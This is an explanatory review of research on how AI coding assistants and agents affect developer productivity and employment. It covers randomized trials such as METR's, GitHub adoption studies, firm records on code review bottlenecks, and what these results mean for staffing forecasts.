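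Kwa's method gives much less certain results for the newer 45x figure. The basic formula gives √45, or 6.7 times the research. The elasticity mattered little for the eightfold figure because its effect happens to nearly cancel out when code output has grown by about *e*², or 7.4 times. At 45 times, the model gives 3.7x with an elasticity of 0.5 and about 12x with an elasticity of 2. Kwa also warns that researchers who have no time to read their agents' code may let it become bloated, so the 45x figure may overstate real output by more than the eightfold one did.

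### Why headline figures aren't comparable

Academic researchers also disagree about what to measure when they study productivity. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI coding assistants in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and found 187 different markers, their term for ways of assessing productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used about five markers.

Even studies of the same outcome can be hard to compare. Some researchers timed how long developers took to finish a task, while others asked developers to estimate the percentage of time saved or to rate their agreement with a statement. Some used artificial exercises and others real work. Wittig and colleagues conclude that such results usually show only whether people became faster or slower, and that researchers can't compare the size of the effects. Two measures of nearly the same thing can also give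 opposite results. One study in their review found that pull requests took significantly longer to merge, but that more of them merged on time.

Among the studies that set out to measure productivity, results based on developers' perceptions were also more often positive (71%) than those based on objective measures (55%). Some questionnaires can't clearly record harm, because a developer who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that the tool made no difference or that it made things worse. The 16-point gap doesn't measure how much people exaggerate, because the two groups of results cover different studies and outcomes. Positive objective results still outnumbered negative ones by 42 to 11, so not all reports of gains should be dismissed as wishful thinking.

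The effects also depend on who uses the tools and for what. Only 15 of the 27 studies that set out to measure productivity discussed how such factors related to their results. Across those studies, Wittig and colleagues found 44 factors, 21 of which came from METR's 2025 trial. Junior developers seemed to benefit more than senior ones, for whom the findings conflicted, and gains tended to be smaller on more complex tasks. A larger speedup for juniors could make them better value to an employer. It could also come from simple tasks that a senior developer can now hand to an agent, which would give the employer less reason to hire a junior.

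## Randomized trials of developer productivity

Developers who take up AI tools differ from those who don't. They may be more enthusiastic about their work or be starting a project that suits AI, so a rise in their output could have causes other than the tools. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign which developers may use AI, or on which tasks. With enough developers or tasks, the two groups should be alike on average in every other way, including ways that nobody thought to record. Researchers can then attribute a difference in speed to AI, within a margin of error for chance.

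Random assignment makes trials the best evidence on whether AI speeds up workers. But the people, tasks and tools in a trial may not be typical of programming in general, and results vary widely. In the main trials, developers took anywhere from 56% less time to 19% more time with AI than without it.

### Trials of autocomplete

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which 95 freelance programmers wrote a small web server in JavaScript. It ran in May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release. The program had to read the text of a request and return the text of a response, without handling any network traffic. Participants could see the 12 tests it had to pass. They earned $160 if they finished within half an hour and $20 if they took more than two and a half hours. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average,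 compared with 161 for those without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

Only 35 people in each group completed the task and the survey. Dropouts can make randomly assigned groups less comparable, but the completion rates were similar (78% with Copilot and 70% without), so dropouts probably don't explain such a large gap.

A 55.8% cut in time means that people worked about 2.3 times as fast, but Peng and colleagues call it a 55.8% increase in productivity when they consider what the result would mean for the 4.6 million Americans in computer and mathematical jobs. They also warn that the benefits may vary with the task. That warning deserves more weight than the extrapolation, because the trial covered only one exercise, and its clear specification and visible tests are also what make a project easy to demonstrate.

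Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied ordinary work instead. They combined trials of Copilot with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Microsoft and Accenture gave only a random group access for several months. The manufacturer gave everyone access within two months, in random order. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error of 10.3 points implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

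The 26% figure is the estimated effect on people who used the tool, and many who could have used it didn't. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers who received an invitation signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues therefore compared everyone who had access with everyone who didn't, and scaled up the difference to account for low take-up. For example, if 40% of a group took up the tool and the whole group's output rose by 10%, the effect on users would be 25%. Comparing the whole groups preserves the benefit of random assignment, but scaling up the difference magnifies the noise. Results varied across the three experiments, according to the abstract of the version published in a management journal.

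Google's trial resembled Peng's more closely but used a harder task. In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024) asked 96 of the company's engineers to add a service that logs messages from a fictional product. The engineers started with ten files and 474 lines of unfamiliar code, and had to update the tests and build files too. Half could use three in-house AI features, including autocomplete and a tool that turned written requests into code. After adjusting for differences between the engineers, the researchers estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

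### METR's early-2025 trial

Forecasters could have concluded from these trials that AI speeds up programmers by at least a fifth. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) then reported a trial at METR in which AI slowed programmers down. The 16 participants had, on average, worked for five years on the open-source projects they were tested on and made about 1,500 commits. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had high standards for accepting changes.

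Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported how long they worked on each task, including any changes after a colleague's review. METR paid them $150 an hour.

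The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. This estimate is adjusted for task difficulty. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, according to the developers' predictions.

METR randomized tasks rather than people, so it could compare each developer's work with AI to the same developer's work without it. Counting pull requests could mislead if developers split the same work into more pieces when they use AI, and METR avoided this problem by defining the tasks in advance. But 16 people are a small sample of programmers, however many tasks they do, and the interval only narrowly excludes no effect.

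### Why AI slowed these developers down

METR was surprised by the slowdown and looked for explanations in the recordings, surveys and interviews. The later version of the paper considers 21 factors and finds evidence that five of them contributed:

- Developers expected too much of AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects well and could work quickly without it. The slowdown was larger on tasks of a kind they had often done before.
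- The projects were large and complicated, and developers reported that AI sometimes changed unrelated parts of the code.
- AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before starting again without it.
- Much of what developers knew about the code was not written down. For example, AI could not tell that an odd-looking line had to stay because older software depended on it.

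With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code.

METR found evidence against six other explanations for the slowdown. Developers mostly used the best models available at the time, and rarely used AI when they weren't supposed to (three cases in 54 recordings). The slowdown also appeared among developers who stuck with an editor similar to their usual one, and when METR measured or calculated the effect in other ways.

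The evidence on the remaining ten factors was mixed. For instance, developers may have done more than a task required when AI made extras easy. They wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the predicted length of the task, though that could be chance. But if this explained the slowdown, the developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks should have been slowed down more than the others, and they were slowed down less.

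It is also hard to tell whether developers were slower with AI because they lacked practice with Cursor. Performance didn't clearly improve over the first 50 hours of use. The only developer then known to have used it longer appeared to work about 25% faster with AI, which seemed to show that skill with the tool could reverse the slowdown. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. That developer had been slower with AI, and including their tasks cuts the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to settle questions about subgroups, and this subgroup has only two developers.

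### Believed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. AI had actually increased it by 19%. METR also asked outside experts to predict the result. Economists expected a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers' predictions of how long individual tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without. They could tell a long task from a short one, but they couldn't tell how AI would change the time a task took. They had no easy way to learn this from experience, because after doing a task one way, they couldn't do it fresh the other way to compare.

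People can also underestimate how much AI helped them. In Peng's trial, people who had used Copilot estimated on average that it had made them 35% more productive, well below the measured gain. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about the tool, gave the same average estimate of how much it would have helped. In both trials, people's estimates after using AI were close to those of people who hadn't yet used it, whether or not AI had helped. This is a reason to treat self-reported speedups as evidence of what programmers expect from AI, and those expectations may be too high or too low.

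Developers may also value AI for reasons other than speed, so a tool can become popular without saving any time. In METR's trial, some developers said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor afterward. *Dear Diary* (Butler and Haniyur, 2024) combined a randomized trial at a large software company with a three-week diary study. It found that regular use made developers see AI tools as more useful and enjoyable but didn't change how much they trusted the code.

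### How the control group broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out what newer tools had changed. It recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 codebases. Some of the new developers' projects were smaller and less mature. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the results were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect on productivity.

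The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect. METR thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this largely on conversations with participants and calls the trial's data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

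The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Others left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks.

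Holding back even a few such tasks could hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer submits nine tasks that take two hours each by hand and withholds one that would take 20. If AI saves 6% on the nine tasks and cuts the tenth to two hours, total time falls from 38 hours to about 19. The trial would measure a saving of 6% instead of the true 50%. But nobody measured the 20 hours, and the developer might not have bothered with that task before AI.

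METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI, though METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the larger cause. Developers who used agents also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running, or ran several agents at once. Depending on how they counted the waiting time, AI could look slower or faster than it was.

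METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound, because the trial was missing the people and tasks with the highest expected gains. That conclusion relies on developers knowing where AI helps, which the first trial gave reason to doubt. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for it in METR's data. The average time saving was about 6% across all tasks, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers' predictions therefore seem to have had some value, though they were still far too optimistic if an expected saving of at least an hour came to only 12%.

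TFD also roughly corrected for the missing data by assuming that half of the developers and tasks were absent and that AI would have helped with those about as much as in the best cases in the trial. This raised the estimate to 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favored a large speedup and doesn't present 20% as a best guess. But 20% isn't an upper limit, since the withheld tasks could have been unlike any that developers submitted.

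The first trial probably had a milder version of the same problem. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. If others did the same, AI's effect on the developers' work as a whole was better than the measured 19% slowdown, even if that figure was accurate for the tasks they submitted.

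Developers in control groups were reluctant to work without AI even before coding agents existed. In April 2023, Microsoft ended its Copilot trial early because developers in the control group were asking for access. This reluctance grows as the tools improve, so trials that compare AI with no AI become less reliable as their results become more important for forecasts.

### Why the trials disagree

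| Trial | Participants | AI tools | Work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | 95 freelancers | Copilot autocomplete | One small exercise | 56% less time |
| Cui and colleagues, 2022–2023 | 4,867 developers at three firms | Copilot autocomplete | Ordinary work | 26% more pull requests |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | 96 Google engineers | Three in-house features | One task in unfamiliar code | About 21% less time |
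| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers | Mostly Cursor with Claude | Tasks from their own projects | 19% more time |
| METR, from August 2025 | 10 of the same developers | Newer tools, including agents | Tasks from their own projects | 18% less time |
| METR, from August 2025 | 47 new developers | Newer tools, including agents | Tasks from their own projects | 4% less time |

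Some of the difference between the results comes from the units they are reported in. A developer who completes 26% more pull requests in the same hours spends about 21% less time on each, so the results from Google and from the three firms are almost identical. METR's 19% increase in time is equivalent to about 16% fewer tasks per hour.

METR's developers had newer tools than any earlier group, so better tools in the earlier trials can't explain why METR's first result was worse. They used Cursor's agent features on 55% of the tasks where AI was allowed. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes all the earlier research on AI and productivity as tests of autocomplete or chat, which is true of the trials from 2022 and 2023 but not of METR's. The agents in METR's trial were early ones, which is a good reason not to apply the result to those of late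 2026, but they were more capable than the autocomplete that had apparently sped people up three years before.

The type of task is a more likely explanation. A small web server resembles thousands of examples in a model's training data, while a programmer who has never written one has to look up how. Peng's participants also had no existing code to break and no reviewer to satisfy. In METR's trial, a change wasn't finished until it met the standards of a mature project.

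Experience also affects the result, but knowledge of the particular codebase may matter more than years in the profession. Peng and Cui both found larger gains among less experienced developers. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study that reviews this research, says that senior developers who knew their codebases at the firms Cui studied showed little or no measurable speedup. But AI still saved time for Google's engineers, who were full-time professionals with at least a year at the company. They were working in code they had never seen, whereas some of METR's developers had written the code they worked on.

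METR's second trial doesn't fit this explanation well. If familiarity with large, old projects had caused the slowdown, the new developers, some of whom worked on smaller, newer projects, should have gained more than the returning ones, but they appeared to gain less. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance, and the two groups may have withheld different tasks from the trial. Still, the result is a reason not to treat familiarity as the settled explanation.

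Trials also differ in what they count. Becker and colleagues object that AI can increase the number of pull requests without making anyone more productive, because developers may divide their work into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues, however, argue that a company's habits keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. In their data, pull requests rose by 26% and commits by 14%, which would fit smaller pull requests, but the margins of error are too wide to tell. Other trials that counted pull requests have found smaller effects. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, note that field experiments have found anything from no significant change in merged pull requests to a significant increase.

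### The 19% figure as a showcase

METR's first paper includes a table of conclusions that readers should not draw from the trial, including that AI fails to speed up most developers and that it would fail to speed up the trial's own participants in the near future. METR also reported that agents could already write the core of many of the tasks, and that a significant speedup might come soon if progress continued.

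The figure spread without these qualifications. Like a video of an agent building a browser, it was a single surprising result that people could repeat in a sentence. Fortune presented it as a challenge to the idea that AI makes workplaces more efficient. Dubach (2026), in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, listed it first among the key points on March 4, 2026, eight days after METR had said that developers were probably faster with AI by then.

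In July 2026, more than a year after the trial ended, Sina reported the result under the headline *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* ("Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%"), which gives no date for the tools. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a paper about engineers who work with agents, says that the trial used early-2025 tools, but still uses the result as part of the evidence for its argument that human oversight and judgment matter more than automation. That argument may be correct, but a trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't show how much oversight the agents of mid-2026 needed.

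Enthusiasts misused the second trial in a similar way. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, April 2026) responded to posts that presented the 18% figure as a proven productivity boost. The figure came from ten people, its confidence interval included zero, and METR explained when it published the figure why nobody should rely on it.

A forecaster who relied on the 19% slowdown in late 2026 would underestimate how much agents help programmers, and one who relied on Peng's 56% would be assuming that most programming resembles a short exercise. Forecasters need a trial's date and setting, as well as its percentage, to decide whether the result applies.

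### Trials of agents since mid-2026

Researchers have responded to the loss of control groups by changing what they compare. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (July 2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students program a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The researchers chose this limited chatbot instead of banning AI partly because participants in other studies had ignored such bans.

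The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they then did much worse on questions about their own code. In a second task, all the students had to extend their programs using only the chatbot. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because it started with better code. Once the researchers adjusted for that, the group did worse, though the students still preferred the agent.

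The agent also hid differences in skill. Students with weak backgrounds scored as well as strong ones on the first task if they had the agent, but not on the questions about the code. A time trial would have recorded only the speedup and missed the lost understanding, which matters to an employer later, when someone has to change the program or find out why it failed. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by mid-2026, and the participants were students working for extra credit. The trial is therefore better evidence that an agent can speed up work while reducing understanding than of how large these effects are in professional work today.

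*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a study in which engineers at one company worked with an agent for half a day and without AI for the other half, then swapped the order on a second day. Giving up AI for a few hours is much easier to accept than giving it up for half of one's work over several months. But the study had too few engineers to support statistical conclusions about anyone else.

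The newest trial, a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), had no unaided group. All participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

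Everyone had a capable agent, so nobody had a strong reason to refuse to take part, and METR chose the task, so nobody could withhold tasks that suited AI. However, the trial measures the gain from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, not the total gain from AI. People with Fable 5 would be about 3.6 times as fast as people without AI if Opus 4.6 had already doubled their speed, but only 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 had made no difference. A computer can also measure the task's result exactly, and agents do best on that kind of work. The pilot is still the clearest experimental sign that results from early 2026 were out of date by the end of the year.

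### From task speed to employment

Even a flawless trial of task speed would leave most of a job forecast undone. Coding is only part of the job, and the model that Kwa of METR used for Anthropic's researchers can also convert a speedup in coding into a gain for the whole job:

*U* = [*β* × *g*^(*σ*−1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ*−1))

Here *g* is the speedup in coding, *β* is again the share of time spent coding before AI, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. Peng's result corresponds to a *g* of 2.26. For someone who spends half their time coding, output would rise by 39% if each project needs code and other work in fixed proportions (*σ* = 0), and by 63% if code and other work can easily replace each other (*σ* = 2). Both gains are well below the 126% increase in coding speed.

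Suppose that a trial of thousands of typical developers, who all followed the rules, found that AI cut the time for every part of the job by 20%. A company could then do the work of 100 developers with 80. If its customers wanted 10% more software at the new cost, it would need 88. If they wanted 40% more, it would need 112. The same trial result is therefore compatible with the company needing fewer developers or more. The company's output might also rise less than its developers' speed, as Chen and Stratton found in firms' records.

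The design of these trials also prevents them from showing an effect on jobs. Either researchers recruit people and pay them to finish a set of tasks, or a company divides its existing staff into two groups and keeps both. The firms in Cui's study gave everyone access to Copilot within eight months, long before most of them could have changed how many people they hired.

To measure the effect on employment directly, researchers would have to give AI to a random selection of companies, withhold it from the rest and count the staff in both groups for years. Few companies would agree to be in the control group. Even if enough did, the comparison could mislead, because companies with AI might take customers from those without it. Employment would then rise in the first group and fall in the second, and AI would appear to create jobs even if total employment had fallen.

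## Records of work at firms and on GitHub

Randomized trials are hard to run on whole companies, so researchers turn to the detailed records that software teams keep of their ordinary work. GitHub stores the author and date of every commit, and many firms log each task from first request to release. Two research teams used such records to follow AI-assisted code from the first line to the finished product. Both found that much of the gain disappears before the product is finished, and one also counted the firms' employees.

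### Following developers before and after they adopt AI

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They used Microsoft's internal records to see when developers had started using Copilot. For other tools, they looked for traces in public code, such as an instruction file that Claude Code reads at the start of a session.

Comparing each person's output before and after adoption would exaggerate the effect, because people often pick up a new tool at the start of a busy period. The researchers therefore paired each adopter with a similarly active developer who had submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier, and subtracted the change in that developer's output from the change in the adopter's. Going back a year also avoided METR's problem of finding active developers who don't use AI. But any other change on GitHub between the two years would look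 like an effect of AI.

The table gives the increases 21–30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimentation was over.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | All three, cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | About 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | About 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | About 150% |
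| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | About 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | About 30% |

The cumulative figures are sums of separate estimates, and no group of developers was observed moving from autocomplete to agents. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025. For forecasting what happens when developers adopt synchronous agents, the relevant figures are 109% for commits and 20% for releases, not the better-known 180% and 30%. Asynchronous agents have no figure for releases because they can't publish releases themselves. Any extra releases they helped their users publish should appear in the column for synchronous agents, which includes those users' own work.

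These percentages are also averages of individual changes, so people who rarely write code count as much as full-time programmers. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. The least active quarter of developers gained the most from synchronous agents, with 217% more commits, while the most active quarter gained 62%. Weighting each quarter by its usual number of commits gives a total increase of roughly 70%, compared with the average of 109%. Paid programmers probably resemble the most active quarter more than the least active one.

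Counting releases has weaknesses, most of which would make AI look less useful than it is. The researchers had to leave out everyone who had published no releases in the weeks before adoption, which was the majority of developers, so someone who finished a first program thanks to AI isn't counted. Many websites change several times a day without a formal release, and a release with ten new features counts the same as one with two. The results also differed by tool. Claude Code's adopters published 29% more releases, while adopters of OpenAI's Codex showed almost no change.

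### Why more code adds so little to the final product

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with further work, much of it human. Lines of code become files, files become commits, and so on up to releases. If the material arriving at a stage grows by a factor of *A* while the work that people put in there stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

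*G* = [*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The weight *θ* measures how much the stage depends on the incoming material, and 1 − *θ* how much it depends on the work done at that stage. As in Kwa's formulas, *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, here between the incoming material and that work. The researchers estimate *σ* at 0.25, so *ρ* is −3.

Suppose agents write code, people review it, and the two have equal weight, so that *θ* is 0.5. If the agents double their output and the reviewers work the same hours, the formula gives (0.5 × 2⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 1.21, which means 21% more finished work. Ten times as much code yields 26% more, and an unlimited supply would yield about the same, because 10⁻³ is already close to zero.

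The result depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | Code doubles | Code rises tenfold | Unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 155% | 700% |
| 1 | 41% | 216% | No limit |

The four values give nearly the same predictions for a small improvement in AI but very different ones for a large improvement, so data on early tools that made only a modest difference would have been a poor guide to which value is right.

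The estimate of 0.25 comes from the autocomplete figures alone. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines, so the researchers could start from its 228% increase in lines and look for the values of *σ* and *θ* that best reproduced the later figures, which were 0.25 and 0.75. With these values, the formula predicts 54% more files (the measured increase was 51%), 30% more commits (36%), 19% more pull requests (11%), work on 13% more projects (14%) and 9% more releases (10%). The fit is good for a model with only two adjustable numbers, though the researchers call the model highly stylized and don't claim to have identified the true production process.

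The same values imply that even an unlimited increase in lines of code would raise releases by only about 9%, so autocomplete had already produced nearly all the gain in releases possible from faster writing alone. Synchronous agents raised releases by 20%, so they must also have helped at later stages, as the researchers conclude from the figures for files, commits and pull requests. Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that the limit on gains from autocomplete applies to AI in general.

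The ceiling also doesn't hold if people can shift effort between stages. The formula keeps human effort fixed at every later stage, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification. In the example with equal weights, suppose that developers originally split their time evenly between writing and reviewing, and that agents make the writing ten times faster. If the developers can rearrange their week, the best plan is to spend about 85% of it on review. Review is still the bottleneck, but finished work doubles, compared with a 26% rise if everyone keeps to the old schedule.

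### More new apps, but no more use

Software can be released without anyone using it, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. From 2023 to early 2025, 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps appeared each month. By April 2026, the number was about 100,000 a month. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. On Google Play, the number of new apps fell over a long period to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to around 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

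For the three larger stores, the researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals didn't rise. On the iPhone, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Among Chrome extensions, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or people have no time to discover them. They are more confident that the new apps haven't made consumers much better off, because a wave of useful niche programs should at least have attracted small audiences. That seems right for new consumer apps, many of which, like the hobby project ClawDOS, probably replaced no paid work. But most professional programmers work on existing products or on software for businesses, and these counts include neither. A bank that used agents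 to clear a five-year backlog of improvements wouldn't increase the number of new apps.

### Finished work at 700 firms

Employers' own code is mostly private, and the best evidence on it comes from Chen and Stratton. Their data come from Jellyfish, whose software helps managers track engineering teams. The software links code on GitHub to staff lists, calendars, AI usage and Jira, where teams list their tasks. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

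The firms adopted AI at different times, so those that hadn't yet adopted it could serve as a comparison. Suppose firm A gives its engineers agents in March and firm B waits until September. If A's output rises by 30% over the summer and B's by 10%, the estimated effect is 20 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if A's output would have grown at the same rate as B's without the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects took, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing.

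After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. For the earlier assistants, the increases were 12% and 5%, and neither was statistically significant. To measure finished work, the researchers counted the Jira tasks that teams marked as resolved once the code was running in the live product. They also counted epics, Jira's name for whole projects or features. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases could have been due to chance, and the margin of error ruled out a rise of more than 12%.

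To check whether teams were finishing the same number of tasks but bigger ones, the researchers trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each task. They found no sign that tasks had grown.

The increases in code at firms are much smaller than those on GitHub, where developers using synchronous agents made 109% more commits. Chen and Stratton measured the effect of a firm adopting agents, even though many employees may not have used them, while the GitHub study counted only people who did. The firm's average is more relevant to a forecast about staff numbers, although it should rise as more employees start using agents.

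That may already have happened. The authors revised the paper on November 14. The new version covers 720,542 developers at 655 firms, according to *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), an episode of the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream. Woodruff (2026) summarizes its results, which include data up to August 2026, in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version |
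|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 30% | 44% |
| Pull requests | 23% | 36% |
| Finished tasks | Small and not significant; above 12% excluded | 14%, borderline significant |

The best estimate for finished tasks is now higher than the 12% ceiling published three months earlier, so that ceiling is out of date. The two versions cover different sets of firms, so the change can't be attributed entirely to better agents or wider use. The general pattern hasn't changed, since finished tasks still rose by less than a third as much as lines of code.

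### The queue for code review

In the November version, the time from submitting a pull request to approval rose by 56%. Woodruff reports that changes waited 60% longer for a reviewer, and that the review itself took 59% longer, with 39% more comments on each change. Firms had more changes to review, and in the paper's model those changes were also of lower quality.

A firm can't fix this just by hiring reviewers. People who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews, and a new employee needs time to learn it. Firms instead moved existing staff from coding to review. The authors estimate that labor spent on coding fell by 23% while labor spent on review rose by 43%. If engineers had previously spent about twice as much time coding as reviewing, the extra review would have taken up all the time saved on coding.

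Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams given large amounts of AI-written code approve it without much thought, but withdrew the claim after reading the revision, which found no significant rise in bug reports per developer. As Woodruff points out, firms that pay to analyze their engineering may be more careful than most, and the number of bug reports doesn't show how many serious failures occurred.

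Open-source projects may behave differently from firms, because volunteers who maintain a free library can approve a change with little scrutiny or ignore it, while a firm has customers who will complain. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects that had started to use agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 developers in projects with no visible agents, so Awan attributes the change to a general trend. Some of those 228 may have used AI without leaving a trace, in which case the comparison would understate its effect.

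Extra code can take up time in ways other than slowing review. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) compared open-source projects that had adopted agents with similar projects that hadn't. An automatic checker gave about 18% more warnings about the adopters' code, which also scored about 39% higher on a measure of how hard code is to follow. The researchers adjusted for the amount of code, so the increases don't just reflect bigger programs.

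The projects gained speed only if an agent was the first AI tool they visibly used, in which case commits rose by 36%. Where developers had already been using AI in their editors, commits rose by a statistically insignificant 3%, but the code still became more complicated. Some of that increase may have had other causes, because complexity in these projects was already rising two months before the first pull request from an agent. The data also end in November 2025, and METR's maintainers had found that newer models wrote cleaner code.

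Complicated code mostly creates work later, when someone has to change it. If people do that work, it will require more programmers and offset part of today's speedup, but the complexity may matter less than it used to if agents do it. Agarwal and colleagues followed projects for only about six months after adoption, which is too short to tell which will happen.

### Employment at the same firms

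Chen and Stratton also tested the last claim in the chain, that firms employ fewer people. They counted everyone who listed one of the firms as an employer on LinkedIn, and counted engineers by their activity on Jellyfish. They found no significant change in either number after firms adopted agents. The margins of error rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff and of more than 13.8% among engineers.

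The second limit is loose enough that an employer could have cut one engineer in eight and stayed within it. The tighter limit on total staff does little to rule out such cuts, because engineers are often a minority of employees. At a firm with 1,000 employees, 200 of them engineers, a 13.8% cut in engineering would remove about 28 people, or 2.8% of the staff. Both results are therefore compatible with losses that engineers at such a firm would notice, but not with the mass layoffs that some executives have predicted, at least not by March 2026, when the data end.

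The comparison could also miss an effect that reached every firm at once. If managers everywhere hired less because they expected AI to improve, firms with and without agents would shrink together, and the estimated effect would be zero. The totals don't distinguish beginners from experienced engineers either, so studying entry-level jobs requires payroll records that include workers' ages.

Despite their limits, records from firms are far more direct evidence about jobs than any demonstration or benchmark. At hundreds of firms, code output rose by 30% with no detectable job losses. A forecaster who assumed that firms would produce the same amount of code with fewer people would have predicted a 23% staff cut, which would have been wrong for engineers by at least nine percentage points.

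### Are adopters different from everyone else?

None of these researchers assigned AI at random, so their results could partly reflect who chose to adopt it. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying their method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, were briefly more active but showed no lasting gain. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging programs, still made 23% more commits after several months. Docker may have made them more productive. But even if the whole 23% came from adopters being unusually busy, subtracting it would leave most of the 109% gain for synchronous agents.

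The researchers also cite the agreement between their autocomplete results and the trials by Cui and colleagues, but it is fairly loose. Pull requests rose by 26% in the trials and 11% on GitHub, while commits rose by 14% in the trials and 36% on GitHub.

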